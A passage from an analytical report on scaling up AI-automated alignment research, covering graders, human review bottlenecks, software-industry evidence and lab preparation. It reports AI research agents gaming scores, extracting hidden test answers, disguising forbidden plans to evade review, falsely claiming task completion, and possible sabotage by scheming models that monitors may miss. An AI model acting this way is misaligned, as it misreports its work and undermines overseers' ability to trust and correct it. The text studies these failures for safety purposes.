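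Some alignment failures can be scored but are slow to test. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each attempt took about half an hour of training. A failure that appears only after an agent has worked for two days would take about a hundred times as long to check, so the same chips would allow one or two attempts instead of 150. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities as models take on longer tasks.

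People also have to design the scores. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied agents building benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas.

A lab that must suddenly put five times as much AI labor into safety will probably use most of it on known failures that already have benchmarks. This work is useful, and *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) showed that an agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. But the lab could meet its quota this way while making little progress on failures that nobody can measure yet.

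This limit might loosen in two ways. First, better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to judge fuzzy work, which is part of why Anthropic chose that problem. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that if nobody can grade the fuzzy task, nobody can confirm that skill at an easier one has carried over to it. Second, AI reviewers might become reliable enough to provide a score themselves. The reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used mostly rejected the agents' drafts, which is encouraging, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

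### Errors that look like results

Agents can also score well without doing the intended research. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one agent ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct. Others worked out hidden test answers by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and comparing the scores. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

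In the study of ten failures, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get past review. None of the 39 became a reported method.

Mistakes in open-ended work can be harder to see. An expert on the question immediately spotted the error in the argument that no detector could exist. If an agent concluded just as confidently that no signal inside a model reveals deception, and nobody had spent months on that question, a lab might abandon research that would have worked.

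Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in alignment research done by AI agents could go unnoticed on a large scale even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Training that rewards agents for work people approve of removes only the errors people notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a file a name that lets the model under test recognize that it is being tested.

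Many correct-looking results can also share one hidden flaw. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own, and ten AI-written papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and provide no evidence, the chance is about 2 percent. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, so adding more of them would not reduce this risk much.

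### Relying on researchers nobody fully trusts

Deliberate sabotage is a separate danger. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps establish that the next is safe, so the first generation must not be scheming and every later assessment must be right. If each assessment had a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one error over six generations would be about one in four.

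Scored tasks offer some protection against an untrustworthy AI researcher. In the study of ten failures, the agents never saw the test examples, and separate software did the scoring. A misaligned agent could not easily have faked a good result, but it could have looked for a method that fixed the ten measured failures and left an unmeasured one in place. It would have more chances to mislead in open-ended work, because it would choose the question and the data and interpret the results.

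Both the researchers and their monitor in that study were Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, though future models may not. If the monitor catches 80 percent of cheating, the measured rate of 2.4 percent implies a true rate of 3 percent, but if it catches only 20 percent, the true rate is 12 percent. A lab could measure the share it catches by planting known cheats among the transcripts. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested a related skill, locating a hack within a piece of work, and found current agents inadequate at it.

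Another possible safeguard is to use a weaker, better-understood model to align a stronger one, as in the Sonnet 5 experiment. But the two models in that experiment were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. If models improve faster, a lab would have to choose between a trusted model that is much weaker than its successor and a stronger one it has had little time to study.

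A surge of AI labor means many agents working together. A study summarized on Anthropic's alignment blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. A lab that tested its model only one copy at a time could therefore trust a team of copies too much.

### What a larger share would buy

Any schedule assumes some rate at which safety labor reduces danger, the productivity that Gan calls σ. These experiments measured scores on known failures and the quality of two papers, but not σ, and nobody knows how much a better deception score lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

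These experiments suggest that a single productivity figure is too simple. If a score can measure progress in half of safety research, AI might make that half 20 times as fast and the rest only 1.2 times as fast. A lab that needs both halves would then do safety research about 2.3 times as fast overall. Five times as much AI labor might speed up the scored half to 100 times its original pace, but the overall speedup would rise only to 2.4 times. If 90 percent of capability research can be scored, the same AI would make that research about 7.8 times as fast. This is the uneven automation that Cotton-Barratt feared, and it means that the safety share might need to rise just when extra labor does little good.

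If better models made the unscored half five times as fast, safety research would go 8 times as fast with no extra labor. That jump of about three and a half times is close to the fourfold jump at which using compute late became better in Gan's model. The case for a late surge depends heavily on whether agents soon learn to do open-ended research well.

These speeds are invented, but a lab could test for the jump directly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Testing agents on twenty unpublished safety questions at the same budget would cost at most $60,000 in model usage, plus the cost of chips, and would take several days of each expert's time. If agents had a 30 percent chance of writing an acceptable paper on each question, they would almost never fail on all twenty. A lab that ran this test on each new model would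 know whether its agents could use a larger safety share for more than benchmarks, and could publish the result before the schedule raised that share.

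## Preparing alignment research for a sudden increase in labor

Even if agents learn to do open-ended research well, ten times as much labor won't give a lab ten times as much safety research, because some of the work has to wait for people. Suppose people spend 30 hours of a 100-hour project reviewing plans and results. Agents that work ten times as fast finish the other 70 hours of work in 7, so the project takes 37 hours and goes 2.7 times as fast. If review needs only 10 of the 100 hours, the project takes 19 hours and goes 5.3 times as fast.

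In general, if people must do a fraction h of the work at their usual speed and agents do the rest k times as fast, the gain is

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k).

| Human review's share of the work | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | No limit on agents' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

Speeding up review can help more than adding labor. If automatic checks cut the review in a 100-hour project from 30 hours to 15, agents doing the other work ten times as fast would finish the project in 22 hours, a 4.5-fold speedup. Without those checks, agents working a hundred times as fast would give only a 3.3-fold speedup.

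### Chips, models and problems

Even if a lab gives safety a larger share of its AI research labor, a shortage of chips for experiments can limit the work, as review can. Suppose a 100-hour project spends 20 hours on experiments with a fixed number of chips, 30 on review, and 50 on work that agents can do ten times as fast. With agents, the project takes 55 hours, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. A schedule should therefore set safety's share of experiment compute as well as its share of labor.

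Safety researchers outside the labs may also lack the newest models. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best systems to itself, or charge a very high price for them because it could use the same chips to train stronger models. She suggested that a foundation could protect itself by owning shares that rise with the price of compute, or by buying chips, renting them out and taking them back in crunch time. Owning chips wouldn't give it the newest models, so it would also need a deal with a lab. Any compute that labs donated to nonprofits to meet a safety floor would also be less useful without access to those models.

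Agents also need well-defined problems to work on. Suppose a safety team has 40 projects written up and normally finishes 20 a year. At 2.7 times its usual speed, it would need new project ideas in about nine months, and at 5.3 times, in four and a half.

### What happened in software

Software companies have already had to absorb a large increase in AI labor. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged within a year, and the company reached the target in the tenth month. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Part of that rise may have had other causes, and the paper's cautious estimate is that AI use made developers about 1.5 times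 as productive by this measure.

AI labor grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on the company's main AI tool rose about twentyfold, while changes per developer rose 1.7-fold.

Reviewers could not keep up. The number of changes at the company tripled, but its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but this measure misses defects that take longer to appear.

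In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Those using the full range of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

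Demirer and colleagues think human work at the later stages, such as review, limits the gains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at each stage, which corresponds to ρ = −3 in the formula for combining human and AI work. If the two inputs have equal weight, as in that formula, unlimited AI labor raises the total by only 26 percent unless people also do more.

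Even the extra releases may not have helped users much. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. Extra safety papers could likewise do little good if the teams that train models never adopt their methods.

### How far this carries over to research

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, where AI use is most advanced. Researchers in other fields have been slower to adopt agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents. Safety researchers at frontier labs probably resemble software engineers more than social scientists, but policy and governance researchers, whom a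 lab might also want to support, may not.

Safety research may absorb labor more easily than software development in one way, because a new safety experiment is more like a new code project than an old one. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 percent in projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was about 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Adding an experiment's result to the system a lab uses to train its main models is more like working in an old project, so labs may find it easier to run more experiments than to use what they learn.

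Safety research is probably harder in other ways. When a software release is bad, users complain and developers can withdraw it. Mistakes in safety research are harder to notice, so safety teams rely more on the kind of review that the software company cut back.

The closest field evidence comes from AI development. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

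*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Greenblatt's estimate of the combined effect of these limits on safety work. In his scenario, AIs speed up work threefold for one year and tenfold for another. He assumes that integration delays, safety measures and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might waste half the benefit. That would leave about six extra years' worth of progress, a figure he says he reached "quite optimistically". Preparation is mostly meant to recover some of the wasted half.

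### Work with long lead times

Some preparation lies outside research. Cotra advises people to concentrate now on the work AIs will be least suited to do later, especially anything that inherently takes a long time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she gave the example of building physical defences against pandemics. She also thinks an idea such as a treaty between the US and China to slow AI takes years to become familiar enough for politicians to consider it in a crisis.

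She would also like governments to adopt AI faster, because red tape makes this harder for them than for companies. She fears that otherwise the companies will have "fast cars" and their regulators "horses and buggies". An agency that had to check a compute floor by hand would struggle to audit a lab whose AI agents had multiplied its research.

Organizations also need to decide in advance who can approve a large shift. Grants at Cotra's foundation passed through two to four layers of staff, starting with someone fairly junior. She thought that spending a billion dollars on one kind of automated work would need a different process, but she didn't know what it would look like. A lab that plans to move a fifth of its compute could name who will give the order and who must carry it out.

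All of this work should have calendar dates and start well before the trigger.

### What a lab can prepare

A lab could prepare by writing problem statements, building graders and reproducible baselines, reserving compute, training reviewers and doing trial runs. Each of these affects when the safety share should start to rise or how fast it can rise.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, describes several ways to prepare. Where the author expects automation to help most, the post suggests that researchers might spend a good part of their time writing proposals for agents instead of carrying them out. This suits projects that can run in parallel better than work in which each step depends on the last. A useful problem statement would give the question, the method, the results that would count against the idea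 and the minimum effort before giving up. Stating a minimum effort might have helped the agent that stopped exploring after five hours in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

Writing up research problems in advance shortens the delay between the trigger and useful work, so the lab can start its shift later. In the earlier example, a lab that took six months to finish its shift, including ten weeks for deciding, planning and moving labor, had to start at a time horizon of about 14 hours to finish by 40 hours. If ready-made plans cut those ten weeks to two, the lab could start at about 20 hours. With only a vague research agenda, it would still have to start at about 14 hours.

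Graders are programs or fixed procedures that score results. The Apollo post recommends a large set of measures that agents can't easily game, because people will have little time to study thousands of competing proposals. A lab could test its graders on impossible tasks, where the only correct answer is that the task can't be done. A grader that passes work that cheats or falsely claims success isn't ready for a surge of labor. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and another in which 29 percent of GPT-5.5's samples falsely claimed to have finished.

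Good graders let the safety share rise faster, but mainly for the work they cover. The Apollo post predicts that monitoring will benefit early from automated research, while progress on overseeing very capable models depends mostly on new ideas. *Can we safely automate alignment research* also favors starting with research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results to help automate the rest safely. A schedule could raise labor for work that can be graded as soon as the trigger fires, and for other work only as reviewers become available.

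A reproducible baseline is an experiment whose code, data and results are complete enough for new agents to repeat it. The Apollo post's ideal is a pipeline that produces better safety results as soon as someone plugs in a new model. A lab could also rerun its baselines with each new model to look for the jump in safety productivity that would favor using compute late. The lab could save the drafts, notes and failed attempts behind its safety papers, which might help train agents in research judgment.

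Reserving compute makes it easier to raise the safety share suddenly. A lab could set aside chips for safety and let capability teams use them for jobs it can interrupt at short notice. When the trigger fired, safety teams could have the chips within hours. Someone outside the lab would have to keep a record of the reservation so that the lab couldn't quietly cancel it. The Apollo post asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of compute into predictable gains in safety. If a lab has no answer, reserving more chips won't help much, and it should raise the share more slowly until it has one.

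The number of trained reviewers limits how fast the safety share can rise. Suppose 3,600 safety agents each finish one piece of work a week, and 150 people can each review ten. They could review about 42 percent of the work. If the lab gave safety five times as many agents, the same people could review only about 8 percent. A lab that needs six months to train a reviewer must start training at least six months before the trigger, even if it already has enough chips.

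Training may need to include work without AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. They propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people can't explain the work, it stops until they can. A schedule could let the safety share rise only while, say, nine in ten projects passed these audits. This would slow the rise when understanding fell behind, but it would also give a lab that wanted to avoid the shift a reason to train too few reviewers, so the lab would need a separate commitment to hire and train them.

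Trial runs would show whether the other preparations work. Once a quarter, a lab could follow its full plan for two weeks, moving 20 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety. Under Gan's square-root rule, Gan's reference lab would lose about three days of capability progress per trial. The lab would learn how long the move takes, which teams run out of problems to work on, and how many results nobody has time to read.

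Practice with AI could matter a great deal. He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose about 12 percent when they started using AI, 51 percent after three months and 99 percent after nine. If safety teams improved at that rate during a twelve-month window, they would get only about two thirds of the extra output they would have had with nine months' practice beforehand. But the models also improved during the study, and He and colleagues could not separate that effect from experience, so practice may explain only part of the rise.

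If the extra compute in Gan's early schedule produced nothing for the first six months, his equations would put the chance of catastrophe at about 64 percent, roughly halfway between that schedule's 52 percent without the delay and the flat schedule's 75 percent. An unprepared lab therefore has more reason to raise the safety share gradually, but a lab that has rehearsed a single large increase can make it at once.

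### Whether the preparation will still work on stronger models

Preparation that suits today's models may be useless for the later models it is meant for. The Apollo post predicts that AI systems as good as top researchers will make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but still considers it worthwhile for a head start of a few months or years. During crunch time, a few months could be a large part of the time available.

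A rough calculation supports preparing in advance. Suppose 20 people spend six months preparing, which is 10 researcher-years. A lab running the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, with 5 percent of them on safety, gets 96 AI researcher-years of safety work each week. Even if each is worth only a tenth of a human researcher-year, preparation that saves one week of this work would save about as much labor as it took. But the calculation assumes that the preparation does no harm, and some of it could.

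The main danger is old graders, which may keep giving high scores after they have stopped measuring the problem, because a stronger model fails in a way they don't test for. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need new curation for each model as their tasks become easier. Bowkis and colleagues add that the number of ways a model could misbehave grows with its capability, so researchers have more to test for, and each kind of misbehavior may be harder to detect. A lab could check its graders by deliberately training a known flaw into a copy of each new model and seeing whether they detect it. This would identify graders that no longer detect familiar flaws, but it couldn't reveal a flaw that nobody had thought to plant.

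Other preparations depend much less on the model. Reserved chips, approval rules and agreements that give outside researchers access will be as useful with a stronger model as with a weak one. Reviewers' knowledge of the field should also last, though they will have to learn how new agents fail. Problem statements will probably last only in part, since some questions about deception or oversight will remain and others will turn out to be about quirks of a particular model.

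Work that agents will soon do well may be worth postponing. Suppose a project would take a person twelve months, while agents that arrive in six months could finish it in two. Waiting gets the answer in month eight, four months earlier, and leaves the person free to train reviewers or write problems. If the agents arrive in month eleven, waiting delays the answer by a month and could also delay later projects that depend on it.

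A lab can estimate how quickly its preparation goes out of date by reusing the previous model's graders, baselines and problem statements unchanged each time it trains a new model, then counting how many still work. If 80 percent still worked after each generation, about half would still work after three. At 30 percent per generation, fewer than 3 percent would. In that case, the lab should put more effort into reviewers, compute and access, and write its graders and problem statements as close to the trigger as it can.
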